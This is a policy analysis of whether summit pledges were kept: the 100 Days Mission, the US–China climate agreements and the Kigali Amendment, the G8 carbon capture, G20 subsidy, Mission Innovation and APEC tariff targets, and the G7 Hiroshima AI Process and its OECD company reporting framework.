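Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 307 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency. At their summit in Cornwall in June 2021, G7 leaders backed a plan to cut the time for vaccines, tests and treatments from about 300 days to 100. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, had led the group that wrote the plan. It has 25 recommendations and sets three targets for the hundredth day after such a declaration:

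- Regulators have approved an accurate rapid test that people can use outside a laboratory.
- Doctors have a first set of treatments.
- A vaccine is ready for mass production.

The idea came partly from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, which had announced a 100-day goal for vaccines that March. The G7 leaders extended the goal to tests and treatments and gave it political support.

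The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which the British foundation Wellcome hosts in London, was set up to follow the 100 Days Mission until 2027. It publishes a yearly implementation report and has added a scorecard that tracks research funding and products in development for the most dangerous diseases. This is far more follow-up than most summit promises get. But the secretariat has no power over research budgets or drug regulators, so it can't fill the gaps it reports.

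Its reports have repeatedly found that treatments and tests lag behind vaccines. CEPI already funded vaccines, but treatments had no fund of similar size. Even CEPI raised only about $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion it wanted at its March 2022 fundraising summit.

The mpox emergency that WHO declared on 14 August 2024 showed how the commitment worked in practice. WHO approved a vaccine for use by UN agencies on day 30 and the first diagnostic test on day 50, well within the limit. But US regulators had licensed that vaccine in 2019, and the target called for a rapid test, while the approved one needed a laboratory. The leading treatment, tecovirimat, had just failed to speed up recovery in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When that country began vaccinating on 5 October, it had only about 265,000 doses for more than 100 million people.

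Two smaller outbreaks show more progress in preparation. Rwanda began giving an experimental vaccine against Marburg virus nine days after declaring an outbreak in September 2024. Uganda started a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola four days after declaring one in January 2025. Researchers had developed both vaccines and stored doses in advance, as the plan recommends. Both outbreaks ended before anyone could establish how well the vaccines worked.

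Governments can also undo this kind of preparation. In August 2025 the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Researchers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus especially quickly, so the cuts removed some of the capacity that a 100-day response would need. The loss would not show up in the mission's response time until the next emergency, so the yearly reports on funding and research are the more useful check.

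## What did the US–China climate statements lead to?

Barack Obama and his Chinese counterparts agreed on several climate statements and issued them in their own names. Under Joe Biden, the two countries' climate envoys negotiated and issued the statements, so the later ones aren't leaders' joint statements.

| Date | Subject | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Clean Energy Research Center | Obama and Hu Jintao announced it, and ministers signed the protocol |
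| June and September 2013 | Phasing down HFCs | Obama and Xi Jinping |
| November 2014 | Emissions targets | Obama and Xi |
| September 2015 and March 2016 | The Paris Agreement | Obama and Xi |
| April 2021 | Renewed cooperation (Shanghai) | Envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua |
| November 2021 | Working group (Glasgow) | Kerry and Xie |
| November 2023 | Revival of the working group (Sunnylands) | Kerry and Xie |

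### From one sentence to a treaty

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't damage the ozone layer, but many warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Their use was growing fast because they were replacing chemicals that countries had to give up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

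On 8 June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to work with other countries to phase down HFCs, using "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". The agreement, given in full in the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), is one sentence long and contains no date or amount. Micronesia and Mauritius had already proposed adding HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico had been making a similar proposal for four years. But China, which makes most of the world's HFCs, had opposed using the treaty to control them.

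The presidents met again on 6 September at the G20 summit in St Petersburg and added a more specific promise. According to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013), the next step would be an open-ended contact group under the Montreal Protocol to consider money, safety and an amendment. Radhakrishnan's *Montreal Protocol Meeting (MOP 25)* explains that a contact group is a formal negotiating group, and that the treaty's members normally can't decide an issue until one has discussed it.

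Less than seven weeks later, the treaty's members met in Bangkok, where China opposed setting up the group. *Montreal Protocol MOP 25* (2013), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily record of the talks, lists China among a dozen countries that opposed it. C2ES, an American climate policy centre, blamed a group of developing countries led by India. India had also just signed a G20 statement supporting the use of the treaty to phase down HFCs. Both countries' negotiators argued against wording their leaders had accepted.

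The contact group started work in Dubai in November 2015, more than two years late. One of its two conveners was Chinese, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 27* (2015). By then India, the European Union and a group of island states had all submitted amendments of their own, and the members agreed to work towards a single amendment in 2016.

They still disagreed about dates. A table of negotiating positions from July 2016, published by the Council of the EU (2016), shows that China wanted developing countries to freeze their HFC use in 2025 or 2026, India wanted 2031, and African and Pacific countries wanted 2021. On 15 October, after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, the members settled on three main schedules:

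- Most rich countries cut production and use by 10 percent in 2019, 40 percent in 2024 and 85 percent in 2036.
- China and most other developing countries freeze in 2024 and reach an 80 percent cut in 2045.
- India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few other hot countries freeze in 2028 and reach 85 percent in 2047.

The Kigali Amendment included ways to check and fund compliance, which the presidents' sentence lacked. Members have to report their production and use every year, a committee examines those that miss their limits, and a fund that rich countries pay into helps developing countries with the costs. These arrangements already existed, so negotiators only had to extend them to a new group of chemicals.

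### What Kigali has achieved

By July 2026, 173 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, close to the 90 billion the White House hoped for in 2013. Both figures are projections that depend on how fast HFC use would otherwise have grown.

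China accepted the amendment in 2021 and introduced production quotas in 2024. In September 2026 its environment ministry said that HFC production had been a total of 1.185 billion tonnes below the treaty limit and use 759 million tonnes below, again measured as carbon dioxide (Legal Daily's *纪念《〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉基加利修正案》通过十周年暨2026年国际保护臭氧层日纪念大会成功召开* (2026)). The wide margin suggests that the early limit was easy to meet. Developing countries' limits include an allowance for the older chemicals that HFCs were still replacing, so they start well above actual HFC production. The cuts that begin in 2029 will be harder to meet.

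The United States ratified the amendment in October 2022. Congress had already ordered much the same phase-down in a 2020 law, the AIM Act, which Donald Trump signed in his first term. In June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that upheld the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carries out the law (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). But Trump's second administration has given some industries five more years to switch to other coolants. Some manufacturers would evidently rather keep the original deadlines, since they had gone to court over the delay alongside environmental groups before California sued in July (Chemnick 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*).

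### Did the 2013 promise bring about the amendment?

The argument that the promise made a difference rests on China's change of position. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so no amendment could pass while China, the largest producer, opposed the whole idea. Hart (2013), in *China’s Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, described a shift just four days after the June meeting, and two years later a Chinese official was helping to run the negotiations.

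China also had commercial reasons to change its position. Its factories had earned large sums by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making another coolant, and selling the resulting carbon credits, mostly to European companies. The EU stopped accepting those credits at the end of April 2013, which removed a strong reason to keep HFCs out of the ozone treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that observers in Bangkok also suspected China saw a market for HFC substitutes.

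China's opposition to the contact group in Bangkok shows that the promise didn't bind its negotiators at first. The analysis in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) credits the final deal to seven years of talks, goodwill among delegates and the presence of more than 40 ministers, and doesn't mention the 2013 agreements. This is only weak evidence that the agreements didn't matter, because the analysis is mainly about the last year of negotiations. The promise probably made the amendment happen sooner by making it respectable for China to negotiate. It can't explain why India changed its position, or why the final dates were earlier than China had wanted that July.

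### The targets of November 2014

On 12 November 2014 in Beijing, Obama and Xi announced emissions targets for their countries. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and about 20 percent of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by then. Both said they would make "best efforts" (quoted in pv magazine's *US, China vow to cut CO2 emissions*) to do better, with the United States aiming for 28 percent and China for an earlier peak.

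| Target | Result so far |
|---|---|
| US emissions 26–28% below 2005 in 2025 | About 18% below |
| Chinese carbon dioxide peaks around 2030 | Roughly flat since early 2024 |
| 20% non-fossil energy in China by 2030 | Nearly 20% in 2024 |

The American figure is an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which found that emissions rose by about 2 percent in 2025. The United States missed its target by at least eight percentage points. China reached its energy target about six years early, and its emissions may have peaked, but this won't be certain until they have fallen for several years.

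China did not necessarily try harder than the United States. Obama's previous goal had been to cut emissions to 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020, according to AMWA, an association of American water agencies. That required a cut of about 1.1 percentage points a year, while the new target required about two points a year after 2020. The main policy for power stations, the Clean Power Plan, never took effect because the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 and Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019. Emissions fell anyway, largely because gas and renewable energy became cheaper than coal. By 2025, US emissions had fallen about as far as Obama's previous goal required by 2020.

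China's target set a date for its emissions to peak but no maximum level, so China could meet it however much emissions rose over about 15 years. China's emissions are now roughly a fifth higher than in 2014. The US target had a baseline and a number, so it was easy to see that the United States missed it.

### Were the targets new?

In the 2014 announcement, China agreed for the first time to a peak in its emissions. How demanding the date was depends on when emissions would have peaked without the pledge, and researchers disagreed about that. In 2011 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, projected a peak between 2027 and 2033 without any such pledge. In 2014 a team from MIT and Tsinghua University expected emissions to level off around 2040 under existing policies, and around 2030 only if China carried out the stronger measures it had recently announced.

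The MIT and Tsinghua projection makes the pledge look deeper, but it also supports the view that Xi was reporting a domestic plan. China had adopted the stronger measures before the announcement. It had been restricting coal around its largest cities since 2013, mainly to reduce air pollution, and it already had a target of 15 percent non-fossil energy by 2020. Going from 15 to 20 percent over the following decade would have been slower than the growth already planned up to 2020.

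China then built far more than the pledge required. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* estimated that China would need another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of zero-emission power by 2030. By the end of 2024, China had added more than that in wind and solar alone. Falling costs and China's wish to dominate solar panel and battery manufacturing explain this growth much better than the 20 percent pledge, which was too small to account for it.

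The American target also drew on existing plans, since the EPA had proposed the Clean Power Plan five months earlier. The announcement therefore mostly recorded what both governments were already preparing. It may have made those plans harder to drop, but this had little effect in the United States once the president changed.

### What the announcement did for Paris

The announcement had a clearer effect on diplomacy. The Wilson Center's *What's Next for US-China Climate Relations* says it helped lead to the Paris Agreement of December 2015, and some of that influence shows in the agreement's wording. For two decades, UN climate talks had divided countries into rich ones with duties to cut emissions and poor ones without. Obama and Xi kept the principle that responsibilities differ but added "in light of different national circumstances", which allows a country's duties to change as it grows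 richer. Negotiators in Lima used the same phrase a month later, and it is now in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement.

Governments had already settled the basic design of the Paris Agreement in Warsaw in 2013, when they decided that each country would choose its own target. The EU had also announced a cut of at least 40 percent by 2030 a few weeks before the Beijing meeting, so some agreement was likely even without the US–China statement. But the two largest emitters had blamed each other for years, and once both committed, other countries lost a common excuse for waiting.

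Obama and Xi also sped up the start of the Paris Agreement, which could take effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of world emissions had joined. In March 2016 the two presidents promised that their countries would sign it on 22 April and join as early as possible that year. Both countries joined on 3 September, adding about 38 percent of world emissions to the total, and the agreement took effect on 4 November. The promise was quick and easy to check, and each president could carry it out without new legislation.

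### A research centre with a budget

The US–China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) had money and named institutions from the start. Obama and Hu announced it on 17 November 2009, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu signed the protocol for the United States. The centre would study efficient buildings, cleaner coal and clean vehicles, with at least $150 million over five years (USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center* (2009)).

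The two countries split that sum equally, and half of the total came from companies, universities and other partners, according to an annual report by CERC. Each government's share was therefore about $37.5 million, or $7.5 million a year.

The centre did what the presidents had said it would. Three consortia of researchers started work under agreed rules for protecting and sharing inventions. The 2014 announcement extended the centre to 2020 and added research on the links between energy and water (Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*). The new research had a budget of $50 million, of which the US Energy Department would pay $12.5 million (Breaking Energy's *Department of Energy Selects U.C. Berkeley to Lead Consortium* (2015)).

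It is much harder to say what the research achieved. *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed the centre and two other programmes. It found some results but weak monitoring, and recommended that the Energy Department set targets for the centre as a whole and track progress against them, more than five years after the centre began. Reports of patents and prototypes can't show whether the same laboratories would have produced them without Chinese partners, and a budget this small could hardly have changed either country's emissions.

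The second term ended in 2020, during Trump's trade war with China, and the governments don't appear to have renewed it. The fixed budget and signed protocol had kept the centre running through one change of president in each country, but they didn't oblige either government to extend it.

### The envoys' working group

Kerry and Xie restarted cooperation with a statement in Shanghai in April 2021. That November, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, they announced a working group and promised joint efforts on coal, methane and forests, as the podcast *Positive Breakthroughs* recounts. Their declaration said the group would meet regularly, but it had hardly begun when China suspended climate talks on 5 August 2022, in retaliation for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The dispute was unrelated to climate, and nothing in the declaration could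 have protected the group from it.

The envoys agreed to put the working group into operation in the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, just before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. The group started work by video in January 2024, and China Daily presented it as a way to carry out the two presidents' consensus (Li (2024), in *Work group with US eyes climate plan*). Officials met in Washington in May and discussed methane, deforestation and cooperation between cities, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. They met again in Beijing in September and compared preparations for their 2035 climate targets (Gao and Gao (2024), in *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action*).

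The group doesn't seem to have met since. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (Mathiesen and Weise, 2025) described as "reneging on past deals with Beijing". A year later, he also ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention.

China nevertheless carried out two of the envoys' promises. In November 2023 it published the national methane plan it had promised in Glasgow, although the plan has no target for total methane emissions. At Sunnylands both sides had agreed that their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had covered mainly carbon dioxide. In September 2025, eight months after the Americans had left, Xi announced that China would cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10 percent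 below their peak by 2035. The Sunnylands statement may have influenced that choice, but nearly 200 governments had also encouraged such targets at the UN climate conference in Dubai, a month after Sunnylands.

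## Were the clean technology targets set by groups of leaders met?

Larger groups of leaders have also set clean technology targets. The four below each had a number, a deadline or both. Governments missed the carbon capture and research targets and made little lasting progress on subsidies. They probably came close on tariffs, where they had the least to change.

| Promise | Starting point | Who followed it up | Result |
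|---|---|---|---|
| G8, 2008: launch 20 large carbon capture projects by 2010 | Five running | International Energy Agency and two partners | One launched by April 2010 |
| G20, 2009: phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term" | None agreed | Ministers, with voluntary reviews chaired by the OECD | $794 billion in subsidies in 2023 |
| Mission Innovation, 2015: double clean energy research spending in five years | Each member chose its own | A secretariat, using an annual survey | Up 27 percent where comparable data exist |
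| APEC, 2011 and 2012: tariffs of 5 percent or less on 54 goods by the end of 2015 | Average of 2.6 percent | APEC's trade committee | Plans from all 21 members, but no official count of who was on time |

### Twenty carbon capture projects

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and burying it. Before the G8's 2008 summit in Hokkaido, Japan, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, and a forum of governments interested in CCS recommended that the G8 commit to at least 20 full-scale projects by 2010. The leaders used weaker wording. The IEA quotes them as saying they "strongly support the launching of 20 large-scale CCS demonstration projects globally by 2010", taking national circumstances into account. They didn't say who would build the projects or how many each country was responsible for, but a year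 later they were calling their 2008 statement a "commitment".

The leaders also didn't say what "launching" a project meant. The IEA's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2010) lists seven criteria that the IEA and its partners wrote for it in 2009. A coal power project had to capture about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a gas or industrial project about half that. Each project had to connect capture, transport and storage, and have an identified storage site, a monitoring plan, a strategy for involving the public and enough money to reach operation. It also had to plan to start before 2020, so a project could count as launched by 2010 without having stored any carbon dioxide.

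The IEA and its partners assessed 80 existing and planned projects and counted only one, Gorgon in Australia, as newly launched, though a looser definition would have produced a very different result.

| Definition of a launch | Projects by April 2010 |
|---|---|
| Began operating after the 2008 summit | 0 |
| Meets all seven criteria | 1 |
| Meets at least six | 7 |
| Meets at least five | 19 |
| Meets at least four | 36 |

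If the IEA had required projects to meet only five criteria, it could have reported 19 launches out of 20. The number of projects already running also depended on the definition. The G8 Research Group counted 14 in its interim report on the promise, while the IEA counted five because it required full monitoring of the stored gas.

All five projects were older than the promise, and none captured carbon dioxide from a power station, as Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target* pointed out. Four captured it from natural gas production, where companies often have to separate it before they can sell the gas. About two thirds of the 80 projects were for power generation, where capture is a large extra cost.

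By April 2010 governments had committed between $26.6 billion and $36.1 billion and announced 19 to 43 projects for 2020. But carbon prices of $15 to $35 a tonne were too low to make carbon capture profitable. Norway's carbon tax of about $55 a tonne had been a major reason for building two of the five existing projects, Sleipner and Snøhvit.

Most of the announced carbon capture projects never opened. The European Commission and Britain had planned 8 to 16 between them, and none was running by the end of 2020. Australia's Gorgon project was due to start burying carbon dioxide in 2014 but started in 2019. The IEA had estimated that the G8's goal of broad deployment would need about 100 facilities, but the Global CCS Institute counted 26 commercial facilities operating worldwide in 2020.

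The institute is the clearest effect of the promise. Australia announced it two months after the summit, with funding of about A$100 million a year, and the IEA calls it a direct result of the G8 declaration.

### Subsidies without a definition

In Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders promised to "rationalize and phase out over the medium term" inefficient fossil fuel subsidies that "encourage wasteful consumption". They did not define these terms, and each government decided which of its own subsidies qualified. Several, including Britain and Japan, reported that they had none.

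There is more than one way to measure a fossil-fuel subsidy. The IEA measures how far a fuel's price falls below a reference price, according to the OECD's *G20 Update on recent progress in reform of inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies* (2019). The OECD also keeps a list of government payments and tax breaks, many of which go to producers and don't lower the price at the pump.

Under the IEA's method, subsidies can fall without any reform. If a government fixes petrol at 50 cents a litre while the world price is 80 cents, the subsidy is 30 cents. If the world price then falls to 60 cents, the subsidy falls to 10 cents, although the government has done nothing. By this measure, consumer subsidies worldwide fell from about $558 billion in 2008 to $312 billion in 2009, mainly because oil prices had dropped. If the G20's 2009 promise had been to halve subsidies from their 2008 level, it would have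 been almost met by the end of that year.

In 2013, G20 finance ministers proposed voluntary peer reviews of fossil fuel subsidies, and that December China and the United States agreed to review each other. Germany and Mexico followed, then Indonesia and Italy. Each government under review described its subsidies to a panel of officials from other countries and international organisations. China's panel included the United States, Germany, Indonesia, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's *G20 peer review of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies*. The OECD chaired the panels and drafted the reports.

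The reviews produced useful information but did not oblige governments to end any of the measures they examined. Germany's review identified 22 measures that cost $17.6 billion in 2016, and Mexico's identified ten that cost $2.6 billion, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network. By 2021 the panels had evaluated more than 140 measures (OECD, 2021). Only six of the G20's 19 countries completed a review, all between 2016 and 2018 (copies are in QUNO's *G20 Peer Reviews*).

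*Solo Acts*, by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research organisation, gives the latest total. G20 governments spent $794 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2023. Emerging economies nearly halved theirs from 2022, while advanced economies increased theirs by almost 15 percent. Much of the fall in emerging economies probably came from fuel getting cheaper after prices soared in 2022, following Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

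Some governments did reform their fuel subsidies. India stopped controlling diesel prices in October 2014, and Indonesia ended most petrol subsidies in January 2015. Oil prices were falling steeply, so drivers hardly noticed, and both governments wanted the money for other things. IISD gives the G7 and G20 promises partial credit for a few national steps, such as Canada's framework for phasing out inefficient subsidies.

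Setting a deadline didn't help much either. In 2016 the G7 leaders set 2025 as the date for ending inefficient subsidies, but they still didn't define which subsidies were inefficient. The G20 has since turned to other priorities. In September 2026 the United States hosted the group's energy ministers at what it called an "Energy Abundance Ministerial" (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances U.S. Energy Priorities at G20 Energy Abundance Ministerial*, 2026).

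### Doubling research budgets

The leaders of 20 countries launched Mission Innovation on 30 November 2015, the first day of the Paris climate conference. Under its founding statement, each country would "seek to double" its public spending on clean energy research and development over five years. Each country also had to publish information on its research every year, a duty worded more firmly than the spending target because countries "commit" to it.

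The statement gave no baseline. Members chose their own baselines and definitions of clean energy, and a secretariat surveyed them each year. Mission Innovation's *Impact Report* (2019) said members were "on track", with spending 55 percent above their baselines. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), a Washington think tank that had campaigned for the doubling, found that members had reported an increase of $4.6 billion since 2015, but that IEA data showed an increase of only $2.6 billion. Doubling their spending required an increase of about $9 billion by 2020.

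The two sources also differ on the final result. Mission Innovation (2021) listed eight countries in June as having doubled their spending, but only one of the eight did so in the IEA data compiled in ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023).

| Country listed as having doubled | 2015 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $652m | $1,390m | +113% |
| Canada | $583m | $907m | +56% |
| Netherlands | $265m | $409m | +54% |
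| Japan | $2,874m | $3,311m | +15% |
| South Korea | $794m | $891m | +12% |
| Norway | $300m | $297m | −1% |
| Finland | $321m | $189m | −41% |
| Chile | $13m | $6m | −52% |

Spending rose by 27 percent, from $21.1 billion to $26.8 billion, according to ITIF's totals. ITIF reports a rise of only 16 percent because it averages the countries' percentage changes, so Chile's $13 million counts as much as the United States' $6.9 billion. ITIF's data leave out China, which Mission Innovation (2021) credits with almost 40 percent of the increase that members had reported by 2020.

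The number of successes also depends on the deadline. Spain had more than doubled its spending by 2021 and France by 2022, so three countries instead of one would have met a deadline set two years later.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

A doubling target should be easy to check, because it needs only a starting figure and a final one. But Mission Innovation had at least four collective starting figures:

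- $10 billion a year, which is implied by the plan to double spending to $20 billion that Leggett (2015), in *Doubling Research and Development for Clean Energy*, described at the launch
- $15 billion a year, which ministers announced at their first meeting in June 2016
- $8.1 billion a year, the combined baseline of the 18 members that reported in 2020
- $21.1 billion a year, the IEA figure used by ITIF

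Mission Innovation says that by the end of the five years, its members were spending $5.8 billion more per year than in 2015.

| Baseline | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| $8.1 billion | 5.8 / 8.1 | 72% |
| $10 billion | 5.8 / 10 | 58% |
| $15 billion | 5.8 / 15 | 39% |
| $21.1 billion | 5.8 / 21.1 | 27% |

The last column shows how much the starting figure alone can change the result. Its four values aren't estimates of the same thing, because the baselines cover different countries and kinds of research. Members as a group missed the target under all four baselines.

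The choice of baseline can determine whether a country met its target. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on renewable energy research and $300 million on nuclear power and CCS research. Five years later, it spends $200 million on renewables and $200 million on nuclear power and CCS. It has doubled its spending if the baseline covers only renewables, but if the baseline covers all low-carbon energy, its spending has stayed at $400 million.

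Something similar may have happened in practice. Several members left nuclear power or CCS out of their baselines, although the IEA counts both as low-carbon. China included CCS and cleaner fossil fuels, which made up about 40 percent of the spending it counted in 2018. A government may have good reasons to concentrate on solar power, but a narrow baseline makes doubling easier and lets the government take credit for money it has moved from elsewhere.

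### Did the promise raise spending anyway?

Mission Innovation missed its target but seems to have had some effect. Jonas Meckling and colleagues studied energy research funding in eight major economies and found that Mission Innovation and technological competition from China were the strongest drivers of new clean energy spending (UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation*). The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers worked, adds that the increases lasted at least three years after the launch and that government documents attributed them to Mission Innovation.

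The documents are the most persuasive evidence because they connect the promise to budget decisions. The statistics are weaker because all eight economies joined Mission Innovation, which left no similar group outside it for comparison, and because other things happened around the same time, including the Paris Agreement. Still, this is better evidence of an effect than there is for most summit promises.

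The members did not try again to double their spending. For the second phase, which began in 2021, they promised to increase their "collective ambition" without giving a figure. Mission Innovation still exists and plans to hold a ministerial meeting in Paris in 2027. However, the IEA estimates that public spending on energy research worldwide fell by 2 percent in 2025, to $55 billion, and that the US federal budget for it fell by 8 percent.

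### Tariffs on 54 goods

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In November 2011 its leaders promised to agree on a list of environmental goods and cut tariffs on them to 5 percent or less by the end of 2015. Officials negotiated the list until the week the leaders met again, in September 2012, according to APEC (2012). The list has 54 items, such as solar panels, wind turbines and equipment for treating waste water.

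The leaders' text, as quoted by TASS, says that "we will reduce applied tariff rates to 5 per cent or less". It allows for members' "economic circumstances" and protects their positions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Applied tariffs are the rates importers actually pay. The promise did not change each country's bound tariff, which is the maximum it has agreed to charge under WTO rules. A government could therefore later raise its applied tariffs up to that maximum without breaking those rules.

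Many APEC members already complied with the 5 percent limit on tariffs for the listed environmental goods. *Implementation of APEC Environmental Goods List Commitments*, a presentation based on research by the economists Jaime de Melo and Mariana Vijil, gives an average applied tariff of 2.6 percent on these goods in 2011, with bound tariffs averaging 11.3 percent. Only about 12 percent of trade in the goods faced tariffs above 5 percent, though a few of those tariffs were as high as 35 percent. Malaysia's trade minister said that just one item on the list, bamboo flooring, had a tariff above the limit (Eco-Business).

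Bamboo flooring also shows why compliance was hard to judge. Customs codes are often broader than the products negotiators have in mind, and the code for bamboo flooring covers multilayer flooring panels of many materials. Under APEC's draft customs guidance, a member could create a separate tariff line for bamboo or cut the tariff on the whole category. Members interpreted such cases differently, so the same product could qualify for the lower tariff in one country but not another.

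APEC's trade committee tracked the work and asked members for plans. In May 2015 officials were still "ramping up efforts" to meet the deadline (APEC 2015). All 21 members eventually published plans, which APEC keeps on a single page, updated in April 2025. The page doesn't show how many members met the deadline or when the others caught up. Most were probably on time, since so many already complied before the work began. A plan alone doesn't prove that a tariff fell, but anyone could check by comparing each member's tariff schedule for January 2016 with the list.

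The APEC promise also did not stop governments from adding other import duties. In 2018 the United States imposed a special 30 percent tariff on most imported solar panels to protect its own manufacturers. Importers then paid far more than the APEC limit, even though the ordinary US tariff could stay within it.

APEC's list had some influence on trade talks. WTO members had discussed environmental goods for a decade without result, and in 2014 a smaller group of them began negotiating a binding agreement that would build on the list. Those talks collapsed in December 2016.

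### Why the results differed

Cost explains much of the difference in results. Most APEC members had few tariffs to cut and little revenue to lose. Doubling research budgets would have cost Mission Innovation's members billions of dollars a year, and CCS needed large subsidies for plants that would lose money at the carbon prices of the time. Ending fossil fuel subsidies saves a government money, but drivers and energy companies lose out and are likely to resist.

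Success also depended on who could carry out the promise. Governments set tariffs, and many can lower them without a long legislative fight. Companies build most carbon capture plants, so the G8 depended on them to invest. Governments generally offered funding on the assumption that industry would contribute fully.

Research budgets and tax breaks often depend on legislatures. Obama planned to double US clean energy research funding from $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion in five years, which would have required an increase of about 15 percent a year. Trump then proposed deep cuts, but Congress rejected them, and spending rose by 36 percent between 2015 and 2020 in the IEA data. However, Congress worked against the subsidy promise by keeping most of the tax breaks for oil, gas and coal producers that Obama repeatedly asked it to repeal.

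How easily outsiders could check a target seems to have had less effect on what governments did. The G8's carbon capture goal had a number, a date, published criteria and a frank public assessment, but the projects didn't get built. The tariff target was probably the easiest to check, but APEC never published a tally. Good measurement mainly limited what governments could claim afterwards. The G8 could not plausibly say it had launched 20 projects, while a G20 government can still say it is phasing out inefficient subsidies over the medium term.

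## What became of AI promises made at the G7 and the AI summits?

Leaders' promises about advanced AI come from two series of meetings. The G7 took up the subject at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That November, Britain started a separate series of AI summits, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Many of the promises depend on private developers, as the G8's carbon capture promise depended on energy companies.

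### The Hiroshima Process

At Hiroshima, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process", through a G7 working group, to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The instruction, quoted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, was easy to fulfil because it required only discussions.

By October officials had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct. The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as assessing risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed both documents and called on companies to apply the code (G7, 2023). Under the Toronto researchers' rules, neither "welcomed" nor "called on" commits a government to anything.

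The leaders also gave ministers until the end of the year to develop a policy framework and a work plan, and ministers adopted both in December. The G7's *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework* includes several documents that were already public, such as the principles, the code and an OECD report on generative AI.

The leaders had not asked anyone to check whether companies followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, promised to develop ways of monitoring it. A G7 working group then gave the job to the OECD, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025, 21 months after the Hiroshima summit. By then the G7 presidency had passed from Japan to Italy and then to Canada.

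### Who reports, and what the reports contain

The OECD published 25 company reports in 2025 and another 35 in 2026 up to 19 November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta and xAI did not take part in the first round. Chinese developers could not take part in that round, because companies had to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles.

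Many of the other reports come from organisations that use AI or advise on it, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, which has reported twice. A rising number of reports therefore doesn't mean the framework covers more of the companies building the most powerful models.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework in May and listed about 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. By 19 November only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's website. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one. They still have time, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

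The first reports were not very informative. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of them, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, but most answers were general and hard to verify. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. The largest developers tended to rely on policy documents they had already published.

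Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether a company did something without asking how. The OECD also publishes the reports without checking them. The framework is therefore a weak basis for verifying commitments, because outsiders can see what a company says it does but not whether it does it.

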